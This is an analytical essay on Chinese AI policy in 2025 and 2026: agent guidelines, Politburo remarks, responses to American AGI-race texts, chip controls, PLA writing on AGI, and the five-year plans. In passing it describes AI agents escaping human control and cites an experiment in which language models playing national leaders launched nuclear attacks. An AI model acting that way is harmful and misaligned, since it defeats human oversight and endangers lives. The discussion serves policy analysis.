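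On 8 May 2026, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued more specific guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the guidelines as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a separate subject. According to The Straits Times, they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulation of algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

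The word "operational" suggests a more ordinary danger than the one in the frameworks. An agent that ignored a command to stop and emptied a customer's bank account would be out of control in this sense, even if it sought no power over anyone. In a Q&A carried by Xinhua, an official explained the guidelines' background with examples such as phone assistants and cloud-based agents.

The guidelines also serve economic goals. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as a way to carry out the AI+ plan, and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) connects them with Beijing's push for widespread AI integration by 2027. A government that wants agents widely used has good reason to ensure that people can stop them, whether or not its officials have read Western writers on AI risk such as Bostrom.

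The Americans who took the warning to China that spring did not prompt the guidelines either. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe speaking about loss of control at forums in Shanghai and Beijing. They left ten days before the guidelines came out, and by then three agencies must have agreed on most of the text.

### The April 2025 study session

The Chinese experts who wanted a safety institute got something like one in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association debuted alongside an AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying presented it as China's counterpart to the Western institutes and wrote that it had government support. It brings together existing organizations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and over 100 staff,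 but Singer and colleagues found no sign that the Chinese association had its own budget or staff, and its website appeared to exist only in English. They concluded that it mainly served to represent China abroad, and noted that "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese.

Two months later, on 25 April, the Politburo held its second study session on AI, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks. He called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines. He also repeated the 2018 demand for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. AGI does not appear in the readout.

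Specialists who wrote for DigiChina disagreed about how much this changed. Helen Toner was struck by how consistent the readout was with earlier messages, despite everything that had happened in AI since 2018. The choice of Zheng, an older-style researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, suggested to Toner that the Politburo had no special interest in newer developments. Scott Singer called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Singer expected regulation to follow soon and took the session as a sign that the new safety association was gaining influence.

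Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a position between the two. They noted that Chinese leaders had never called AI's risks "unprecedented" before, and that the readout had a whole paragraph on safety where such documents usually have a sentence or two. But Xi did not specify any risks. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered extreme risks, and judged that Xi's remarks amplified China's existing policy but did not change its direction.

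Later events fit their judgement best. The second framework appeared within five months of the session and the agent guidelines a year after it, so officials kept working on AI safety. But in August 2026 a Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting that the country was still speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, whereas Singer had expected imminent action.

ChinaTalk's anonymous author counted Zheng, like Gao, among the experts who had been vocal about AI's risks, but the evidence for Zheng is weak. He had called AI a double-edged sword and noted that technology had sometimes caused disasters for humanity, as many scientists do. For years he had also listed three major challenges for the field, and the last was giving machines "self-awareness, emotions" and the ability to reflect on their situations. The framework's drafters had listed this research goal as part of a catastrophe,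 so Zheng is an unlikely source for their warning.

The same author thought Xi's call for early warning echoed the safety association. In Paris, the association had circulated a document that proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which participants in the third dialogue issued in Venice, defines such a threshold as a level of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line, and calls for much stricter checks on models that reach it. The Chinese version of the Paris document omits the thresholds and calls only for early warning (预警) about dangerous systems.

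Xi also used the word 预警 ("early warning"), but the term is routine in Chinese government. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, has a chapter on 监测预警与应急处置 ("monitoring, early warning and emergency response"). Xi's system has the same three parts in the same order. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and in the national emergency plan that the government revised in February 2025. The 2024 framework also called for emergency plans and drills. Xi's officials could therefore have written this passage using only existing Chinese government documents.

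The dialogues could still have helped to persuade them that AI belonged on the list of emergencies. Xue Lan is the obvious link, because he had lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently on emergency management in 2019. His role also makes it harder to call the idea Western. Xue, an expert on Chinese emergency management, was one of the signatories in Venice, who wanted governments to prepare contingency plans for AI disasters. Chinese ideas about emergency management may also have influenced that proposal.

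### Whose "public good"?

According to the readout, Xi also said that AI can be a 国际公共产品, an "international public good", that benefits humanity. Singer wrote that this language was "directly borrowed" from international statements like the one from Venice. If so, it would be one of the very few phrases in Xi's own remarks on AI with a known foreign source.

In economics, a public good is something, such as clean air, that everybody can benefit from at once and nobody can easily be kept from using. The signatories in Venice applied the idea to safety. An AI that escaped human control in one country could harm people everywhere, so every country gains when any of them prevents such an escape.

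The phrase "global public good" could have reached Xi's drafters in several ways. Xue led the writing of a July 2024 report by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. He signed the Venice statement that September, and Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) used the phrase in its headline. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) took up the idea at Oxford in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a month before the study session. Singer co-wrote that paper, so he knew this history well and was primed to recognize the phrase.

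This sequence makes contact plausible, but it begins in China. If Xi's drafters took the phrase from this circle, they could have found it in Xue's report, which came out two months before the Venice meeting.

ChinaTalk also finds it plausible that the phrase influenced Xi, but points out two differences. First, Xi was talking about the benefits of AI, in a paragraph about helping poorer countries to develop it, while Xue and the Venice group were talking about protection from its dangers. Second, Xi said "international" (国际), not "global" (全球). Xinhua's English report mistranslated the word as "global", which Singer also used. ChinaTalk suspects that "international" leaves more room for China to favour its partners, and sums up the offer as "work with China on AI, you'll get a good deal."

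The difference in meaning is the stronger objection, because Xi has used both adjectives for things that China supplies to others. In May 2020 he promised that a Chinese Covid vaccine would become a "global public good" (全球公共产品). The report to the 2022 Party Congress described the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, as a popular "international public good" (国际公共产品). Xi applied the same term to AI in 2025, again meaning a benefit that China offers to other countries. China had also been preparing such an offer for AI. According to AI Safety in China, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced a plan at the UN in September 2024 to help developing countries build AI capacity.

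Even among foreign texts, another declaration matches Xi's wording more closely than the Venice statement does. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* describes this declaration, which Bengio and the American scholar Alondra Nelson co-sponsored and officials from Alibaba signed. It applied the phrase "global public good" to AI itself, as Xi did. Nobody has shown that his drafters read this declaration either.

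Xi's phrase therefore most likely came from the Party's own vocabulary. Singer's case would be much stronger if Xi had called AI *safety* a public good, since that would have matched the argument of Xue and the Venice group and had no obvious precedent in the Party's slogans.

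## How Chinese strategists and the military read the American race to AGI

Between June 2024 and July 2025, Americans published four texts that presented the idea of a race to AGI in its strongest forms. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* described AGI by 2027 as "strikingly plausible" and called for the US government to take charge of building it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commission member Michael Kuiken argued in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

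In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected rivals to sabotage a country that came close to dominance through AI. They thought the threat of sabotage could deter countries from seeking such dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attack. The fourth text was the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

### The race texts in Chinese

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) surveys 61 Chinese articles, posts and discussions about four Western essays. In 85 per cent of the Chinese items, the writers took no position on the essay's argument. The four essays are Aschenbrenner's, *Superintelligence Strategy*, "AI 2027" (an April 2025 scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence) and "The Adolescence of Technology" (a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the dangers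 of powerful AI).

Aschenbrenner's essay drew 13 items, some of them about a year late, when his hedge fund's returns made him newsworthy. *Superintelligence Strategy* drew six. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, which came later, drew more than 20 each and probably over a million readers. The best summaries came from AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers. Financial sites such as Sina Finance and Wall Street News covered all four essays. State bodies showed less interest. The Paper, a state media outlet, carried items on "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and one state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*.

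Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese items about them mentioned it. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay, which implies about half for the other two. Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* reports that in April 2025 Sina Finance and The Paper both ran AI Era's summary of the scenario, with a timeline that omitted everything about China. Someone also posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors on a Chinese video site, stopping before the part called "Race with China".

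Both studies consider self-censorship the most likely explanation for the cuts, because the original essays were freely accessible in China. AI Frontiers adds that technology readers may simply be less interested in geopolitics. A reader of the edited summaries would learn that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, but not that Americans hoped it would give them a lasting lead over China.

People who read the English originals noticed the race and mostly disliked it. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, a discussion of "AI 2027" drew more than 150,000 views, and some contributors treated the forecast as evidence of what Americans intended. One of them, Hu Yiming, placed the scenario within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI and criticized its hostility to China, especially over chips. Others called it semi-science fiction and suspected that it was written to influence American policy.

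AI Frontiers suggests that China's technology commentators may significantly influence policymakers. This is possible, but the survey counts articles and readers, so it shows only that people in China had noticed the essays.

Chinese replies to the two official American texts are harder to find. The clearest reaction to the White House plan is the remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai, that it made life hard for people in China who wanted guardrails. Three days after the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang announced a Chinese action plan on AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called for "global solidarity". The contrast with the American plan suited the Chinese government, but the conference takes place every summer, and Chinese officials must have finished most of their plan before they saw the American one.

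### What Chinese scholars made of the race

Chinese scholars were more willing than journalists to take a position. Dong's (2025) essay *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published in *China Daily* and on the website of Tsinghua University's CISS, begins with a warning about human survival that Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave in Shanghai that July. Dong asks why countries that agree with such warnings go straight back to competing.

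Dong argued that the definition of AI risk had become something to compete over, because nobody can prove which danger is greatest and whoever persuades the others gains power over rules and markets. In Dong's account, the United States stresses "existential risks" from "frontier models", which draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes its companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong applied the same argument to other participants, including Europe, which talks about ethics because it has experience of regulating, and China, whose talk of a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

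Dong's essay gives no example of a company that profited from warning about extinction, and a company that calls its own product a threat to humanity also invites regulation. Although the essay targets the extinction warning, Dong's suspicion fits talk of a race better. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind China, and other technology companies also used the rivalry to head off regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh has likewise argued that the AGI race narrative serves Western corporate interests.

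*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) treats race talk as an obstacle to diplomacy. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, wrote the essay after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI. Xiao asked both governments to tone down narratives that present every development in AI as rivalry, and to avoid new sanctions just before the talks. The essay also criticizes Beijing for not publishing an agenda, which left Washington to shape many of the proposed topics. Xiao was comfortable with the idea of AGI itself, and encouraged that the heads of Chinese laboratories had begun to discuss it in public.

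Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University, accepts that China and the United States are competing but wants China to compete for markets in third countries rather than for AGI. The subtitle of his essay *China's AI Strategy*, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", refers to Mao's strategy in the Chinese civil war. Di expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, and if he is right, a Chinese rush to AGI would repeat an expensive American mistake.

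Other scholars highlighted American arguments that favoured cooperation. In March 2026 a centre at Fudan University published a Chinese translation of a report on AGI strategy by RAND, an American think tank. Introducing the translation in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) wrote that the editors were most struck by the report's claim that China and the United States both want to avoid futures in which they lose the power to determine their own course. A disclaimer attributed the report's views solely to its original authors.

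Security specialists had been debating for years whether military AI could upset the nuclear balance. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argued in a 2020 article that it could not. They considered current AI a tool for processing data under explicit rules, and expected it to strengthen the great powers' conventional forces but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, two scholars in Shanghai, argued in 2024 that AI would weaken nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and its users are hard to trace. They expected the American military's AI programme to push other countries to make similar changes, and advised China to watch closely and prepare. Neither article is about AGI, but if nuclear deterrence can survive even very advanced AI, the first country to build AGI may gain much less than Aschenbrenner expected.

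None of these writers was stating government policy. Dong's essay, for example, describes China's own "public good" language as a move in a contest of narratives, which a Chinese official would be unlikely to do. When officials did respond to Washington, they tended to object to specific measures. Xiao reports that after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies in 2026, China's commerce ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

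### Export controls as an indirect route

The race idea could have changed Chinese policy even if nobody in Beijing believed it. This would have happened if American officials restricted chip exports because they wanted to reach AGI first, and if those restrictions made Beijing spend more on its own chips. These are separate causal claims, and the argument depends on both.

The first claim is that belief in an AGI race helped produce the controls. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the Biden administration reportedly adopted its controls partly to lead China in AGI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls the race idea the dominant narrative in Washington's AI policy circles.

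This claim is weaker for the earliest controls. Washington imposed the first broad restrictions on advanced chips in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made AGI a common topic in American politics. Officials cited Chinese weapons, military modernization and surveillance, which would have been reason enough. Some of those officials may already have had AGI in mind, but AGI better explains later measures, such as the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which would have limited access to advanced American chips in most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

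The second claim is that the controls strengthened China's drive for self-reliance, which was already well under way by 2022. The state created its main chip investment fund in 2014. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) pointed out that the 2017 plan and earlier AI plans called for Chinese AI hardware. It also described Cambricon, which launched a deep-learning chip in 2016 with money from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and was worth more than $1 billion by August 2017. The American action against ZTE in 2018, which had nothing to do with AGI, then showed Chinese leaders how dependent China was on American suppliers.

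Still, the controls probably made self-reliance more urgent. In February 2023, four months after the first broad restrictions, the Politburo held a study session on basic research, which CSIS connects to China's bid for technological self-reliance. The state chip fund's successive rounds also grew:

| Round | Size, in billions of yuan | Growth over the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 139 | |
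| 2019 | About 204 | 47 per cent |
| 2024 | 344 | 69 per cent |

Growth was already rapid before the 2022 controls and became faster after them. The figures are consistent with a government doing more of what it had long planned, and they are not enough to separate the effect of the controls from that of the trade war or the fund's own momentum.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Asia Society, proposed a more direct connection in DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 study session. He wrote that Chinese leaders increasingly sensed that the United States meant to race to AGI, gain a decisive advantage over China and use it. He read Xi's call for China to master high-end chips and basic software as a direct response to what leaders likely saw as an "existential threat" from falling behind. On this reading, Chinese leaders would have reason to act if they believed that the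 United States wanted AGI and would use it against them, even if they doubted that AGI was near.

This is plausible, because leaders pay attention to what a rival intends, and American officials had been fairly open about their intentions. But Triolo cited no Chinese statement of the fear, and older concerns can explain the passage on chips just as well. Kristy Loke, writing in the same forum, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the session. She concluded that China thought it could win the competition by adopting AI widely, without racing to AGI.

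In early 2026, Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, giving up computing power in the short term for independence in the long term. That choice also counts against the more alarmed version of Triolo's reading. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that April that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

The idea of a race to AGI probably had a modest effect on Chinese policy through US export controls. It likely contributed to some of the later controls, and the controls as a whole gave more urgency to China's existing policy of developing its own chips, which it would have wanted even if it had never heard of AGI. Nobody can say how much Chinese spending resulted from the race idea.

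### Machine command after AlphaGo

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, worried about losing a technological race long before the essays of 2024 and 2025. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, June 2017) reported that AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol seemed to have captured the PLA's imagination at the highest levels and had led to seminars on what it meant for war. The PLA usually draws lessons from other countries' wars, but its strategists drew one from this match because they thought Go required analysis and planning comparable to a commander's. They reasoned that if a machine could outplay the best people at Go, it might take on an important role in command.

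Some PLA writers went further and predicted a battlefield "singularity", when fighting becomes too fast for people to follow. If one side lets machines choose targets and responses in a fraction of a second, an opponent who waits for a human decision will always respond late. Keeping a person "in the loop" would then become a liability, and both sides would feel pressure to let machines make more of the command decisions.

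These officers may have borrowed the word "singularity", but they were not predicting AGI. Kurzweil's singularity depends on machines far more intelligent than people, whereas the battlefield version requires only speed, so a network of missile defences with no general intelligence could bring it about. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* states that it uses "AI" to mean narrow AI unless it specifies otherwise.

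They were, however, describing a different way for people to lose control. In Bostrom's argument, a machine resists people who try to stop it, whereas in the PLA's scenario commanders give up control willingly because they expect to lose the battle if they keep it. American officers have worried about the same pressure. Kania thought the PLA might be less reluctant than the Americans to take people out of the loop, although it also seemed likely to worry about whether it could control such systems.

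In 2017 the PLA had no official AI strategy that Kania could identify, and its writers disagreed. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Others cautioned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should apply it only where it met a military need.

The foreign texts that PLA writers studied most closely were about American defence policy. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy, a plan to preserve its military lead with AI, robotics and related technologies. Kania found that PLA researchers tracked it closely and feared a "generational gap" between the two militaries. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* supports this with a larger sample of 140 Chinese academic articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022. The United States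 appeared in 90 of them and was named more often than all other countries combined. Interest was minimal until 2015, then rose quickly after the Third Offset and AlphaGo.

The sample leans towards enthusiasts because it includes only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, and none of these articles states the PLA's official position. Even so, it shows that the quoted writers' sense of urgency came from fear of American drones, missiles and command systems. They mostly wanted to catch up with the United States, and did not predict that the first country to build a superintelligence would win everything.

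One author in the sample came close to the idea of a race. Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, co-wrote the most cited of the 140 articles, on how AlphaGo worked and what the PLA might do with the technology. In another 2016 article, Hu compared AI with earlier stages of military modernization. He argued that an army that was late to mechanize could buy newer equipment, and one that was late to adopt information technology could gradually catch up. With AI, he wrote, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because war might not allow the time.

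This has the race idea's most important consequence, a lead that the loser cannot reverse, but Hu reached it by a different argument. Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up AI research so much that the leader would pull away. Hu argued that a war might start while China was still behind. He said his thinking was inspired by AlphaGo and "Deep Green", an American military project on software for commanders. A Chinese officer could therefore believe in something like a decisive advantage eight years before "Situational Awareness" without needing Western ideas about AGI, although Western technology had impressed him.

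### AGI in the PLA's newspaper

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese military, gave a full page to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University (Rong and Hu, 2025). The article wrote out the Chinese term 通用人工智能 once and then used the English abbreviation "AGI" throughout. An editor's note defined AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. The translator argues that this rules out the weaker meaning, "general-purpose AI".

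That is largely right, although the authors did not use the term "AGI" consistently. They wrote that large models "prefigure" a future AGI, but later called large language models a representative form of it. When they listed what AGI does on the battlefield, they sometimes seemed to mean software that already existed.

Rong and Hu first claimed that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. It would react faster and know more than people and, more importantly, would accelerate science and technology. They then considered whether it might end war. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey has argued that wars begin when countries misjudge each other's strength or will, so a machine that corrected such mistakes might prevent some wars. Rong and Hu doubted this, because AGI would be opaque and unpredictable, and better intelligence might make leaders overconfident. They also argued that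 AGI would favour the attacker, which would make striking first the best defence and war more likely.

They also doubted that AGI could work as the ultimate deterrent, as nuclear weapons do. AGI would frighten an enemy much less if people kept the authority to fire, but giving a machine that authority would let it make decisions about human lives, which meant nothing to it. They quoted Hinton's remark that he had never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent, and asked whether people could control a powerful AGI. They wrote that AI had to stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values.

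Besides Hinton and Blainey, Rong and Hu's Western sources included the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, on whom they relied for the danger that machines could manipulate people through language. They also cited an experiment in which large language models playing the leaders of countries sometimes launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral starting position. They attributed the experiment to Cornell University, but researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions ran it. Cornell hosts the website where the researchers first posted their paper, and many journalists made the same mistake. The error suggests that Rong and Hu, or somebody they relied on, learned of the experiment from the press.

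The article is therefore strong evidence that two military scholars had adopted the warning about loss of control in its Western sense. Its evidence on the race is mixed. The scholars wrote that China must attend to guarding against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike", and they imagined a war in which the weaker side never got a chance to act. But they gave no date for AGI and proposed no programme to build it first. In an afterword, an editor joked that whenever people think they have covered 90 per cent of the distance to advanced AI, they find they have barely passed 10. The scholars warned that cheap AGI-enabled weapons could start a new arms race. They mentioned neither Aschenbrenner nor the American commission, which had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI two months earlier.

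Hu and Rong signed the article as individuals, and it ran on page 7, in a long-standing column on AI and warfare. Editors check such articles against the Party's positions, so its publication shows that the subject was acceptable, but not that the Central Military Commission agreed with Hu and Rong, who in any case mostly asked questions. Officers would still have taken Hu seriously. He held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system and received a military merit citation from Xi. His audio course on the science of war had over 33 million plays on a PLA education platform by 2020.

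The article also partly fills a gap in research on China's intentions. Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a state-led Chinese effort to build AGI, but he acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector, so his conclusion is best read as a finding about civilian policy. Rong and Hu's article does not contradict it, because a military can worry about an enemy's AGI without building its own. The translator saw no follow-up to the article's larger questions. In 2025 and 2026, public PLA writing on AI turned to more practical matters, such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

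## AGI, adoption and self-reliance in the plans of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, four months after the Politburo's second session on AI, the State Council released the AI+ plan, its policy for spreading AI through the economy and society. In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The AI+ plan does not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan mentions it in only half a sentence. Analysts have nevertheless cited the plans of these years as evidence both that China is pursuing AGI and that it isn't.

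### What the AI+ plan counts

The AI+ plan, available in English as the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), went to every province and ministry. It covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Officials are to promote farm drones, virtual teachers, health assistants and software agents, and encourage universities to give students credit for work on open-source projects. The plan's targets are for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

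The Chinese text expresses the 70 per cent target as a 普及率 (adoption rate) for "applications such as" new-generation smart terminals and agents (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用), but does not specify whether this is a share of people, companies or devices. Smart terminals include phones, computers, cars, robots and home appliances. Geopolitechs took the target to mean that these products would become daily necessities for over 70 per cent of people in China. In *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, Lin (2025) took it to mean the adoption of AI applications in the six priority fields.

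Chinese officials can be more exact, as their targets for 5G mobile networks show. These include an adoption rate of 85 per cent for individuals, defined as 5G phone users divided by the national population, and 45 per cent for industry, defined as the share of large and medium-sized industrial firms that use 5G in their operations. Ministries have since filled part of the gap for AI. CCID (2026), a research institute under the industry ministry, describes new national standards that define AI terminals and grade how intelligent they are. But these standards concern devices, so they do not settle how to count agents, or whose use of them counts. Depending on what is counted, China might reach 70 per cent simply because people replace their phones, or miss it badly if every company has to use an agent.

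Chan notes that the AI+ plan does not directly mention AGI, and that Chinese policy documents set dates for adoption but not for an explosive rise in AI's abilities. The plan does call for research on several technical routes and new model architectures, which leaves room for approaches like Song-Chun Zhu's. The planning agency's reasons for the policy were economic. According to the financial news site 鉅亨網, the agency expected it to raise demand, speed up the shift to new sources of growth and attract foreign investment.

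### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

Five-year plans are among China's most authoritative policy documents and influence budgets, officials' incentives and regulators' agendas for years, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one.

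The half-sentence on AGI is in a section on models and algorithms, after a passage encouraging innovation in AI agents, robots and other technologies. It reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which can mean "explore paths to the development of artificial general intelligence" or "explore ways to develop general-purpose AI". Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report on the draft, uses "artificial general intelligence". Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI". Xinhua is a state agency, so its choice carries some weight, but its translators had also changed Xi's "international public good" to a "global" one.

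The next sentence of the Chinese plan, in Xinhua's text, is a better clue to what 通用人工智能 means. It calls for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models to develop in parallel. The drafters treated general-purpose models, which were already on sale, as existing technology, but they told officials to explore the way to 通用人工智能. They probably meant a more capable technology by that term, although they did not say how much more capable.

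Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is right only if one discounts the item in the 2017 plan, where 通用 may modify "mathematical models". The new clause does not have this ambiguity.

The drafters' choice of verb shows how little they committed the state to:

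| Subject | Key Chinese wording | Instruction to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, basic software | 采取超常规措施 | Take extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
| Research and development | 年均增长7%以上 | Raise national spending by at least 7 per cent a year |
| AI+ | 全面实施 | Implement it fully |
| Very large computing clusters | 论证建设 | Study the case for building them |
| 通用人工智能 | 探索 | Explore paths to it |
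| Spring and autumn school holidays | 探索推行 | Explore introducing them |

The clause has no budget, deadline or responsible agency. AGI is also missing from the plan's list of future industries, which includes quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. Costigan notes that the premier's 2026 work report did not mention AGI either, and concludes that AGI was worth including in the five-year plan but not pressing enough for the one-year plan.

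The clause permits spending on AGI research without requiring it. A laboratory director who wants money for this research can now quote a national plan, and a ministry that wants to fund it has political cover. Trivium China suggests that "exploring" paths also reflects doubt that scaling up today's models is the only route to AGI. The drafters' interest in new architectures supports this reading, although 路径 could also mean a single path, because Chinese nouns have no plural form.

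The clause contains neither the idea of a race nor the warning about loss of control. Elsewhere, the drafters called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, as Xi had in 2025, but *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that the only concrete dangers they named were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

### Is AGI central to Chinese strategy?

Before the Five-Year Plan came out, Johnson argued in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, that AGI was a top priority for the Party. In Johnson's account, adoption and frontier research support each other. Widespread use of AI brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China general intelligence that no foreign government can withhold.

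The point about adoption is a good one, because a government that puts AI agents in factories may still want AGI. Johnson also found 通用人工智能 in programmes well beyond Beijing. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a general AI contest that drew over 120 companies. Anhui had a three-year plan for general AI and a contest that attracted more than 300 teams, and the province subsidised some winners who brought their projects there. But both contests were for "innovation applications", a label that fits versatile software at least as well as human-level machines.

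The argument is weaker where Johnson treats general-purpose large models as AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan general-purpose and industry-specific large models together, and Johnson concluded that AGI was now part of "the operating system of national industrial strategy". But the ministry's term was 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), which the Five-Year Plan uses separately from 通用人工智能 (AGI). Johnson also described the devices and agents in the AI+ plan as "applied AGI". If phone assistants count as AGI, every country with an electronics industry is pursuing it, including China.

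Johnson's chronology also contradicts itself. Johnson quotes the 2017 plan's item containing 通用人工智能 as evidence that general intelligence was a research target from the start, but later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term by name. The later statement is wrong, since the term is in the plan. The error affects Johnson's argument that the term's appearance after 2020 marked a shift from an implicit aim to an explicit one. If the State Council could print the term in 2017 with little consequence, its appearance in later documents proves little without money or orders attached.

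In the article, Johnson also wrote that Xi's 2018 remarks to the Politburo presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi did not use the term. If official texts count as evidence of such ambitions whether or not they mention AGI, no text could count as evidence against them. The Five-Year Plan's clause is better evidence for Johnson's view than most of what the article cites.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that there were no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI, and that China's AI ambitions centred on long-term development. Chan offers three reasons for this: people in China are unsure whether current methods can reach AGI, they expect to catch up quickly if the Americans get there first, and policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet.

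The expectation of catching up is the most important of these reasons, because the idea of a race depends on a lasting lead. Chan's evidence for it comes from a conference at Tsinghua University, where Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can rapidly replicate a technical path once somebody has shown that it works. Officials may agree, but Chan's evidence does not come from them.

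The comparison with electricity may also understate official hopes. Arcesati argues in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing considers AI unlike any other general-purpose technology. The opening of the AI+ plan supports this claim. In it, the State Council promises "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces and profound changes in the relations of production, the Marxist term for how a society organizes work and ownership. Chinese planners expect AI to transform society through adoption over about a decade.

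In much of this disagreement, the two sides are addressing different questions. Johnson is probably right that Beijing would like China to have AGI eventually and is willing to fund some of the research. Chan and The Wire China have a stronger case that the state is not racing to build it first.

### Chan's indicators after February 2026

In February 2026 Chan named three signs that would suggest a sprint to AGI: unrestricted imports of American chips, a state takeover of computing power, and a turn away from open models.

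The Five-Year Plan, released a month later, kept the same direction on chips. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, described the incentives for buying Chinese products. The finance ministry had proposed a 20 per cent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids, and subsidies had reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that used Chinese AI processors. These incentives are evidence against a sprint to AGI, but they do not rule out a slower pursuit. Beijing would also favour Chinese chips if it expected AGI in 2040 and feared that Washington would cut off supplies before then.

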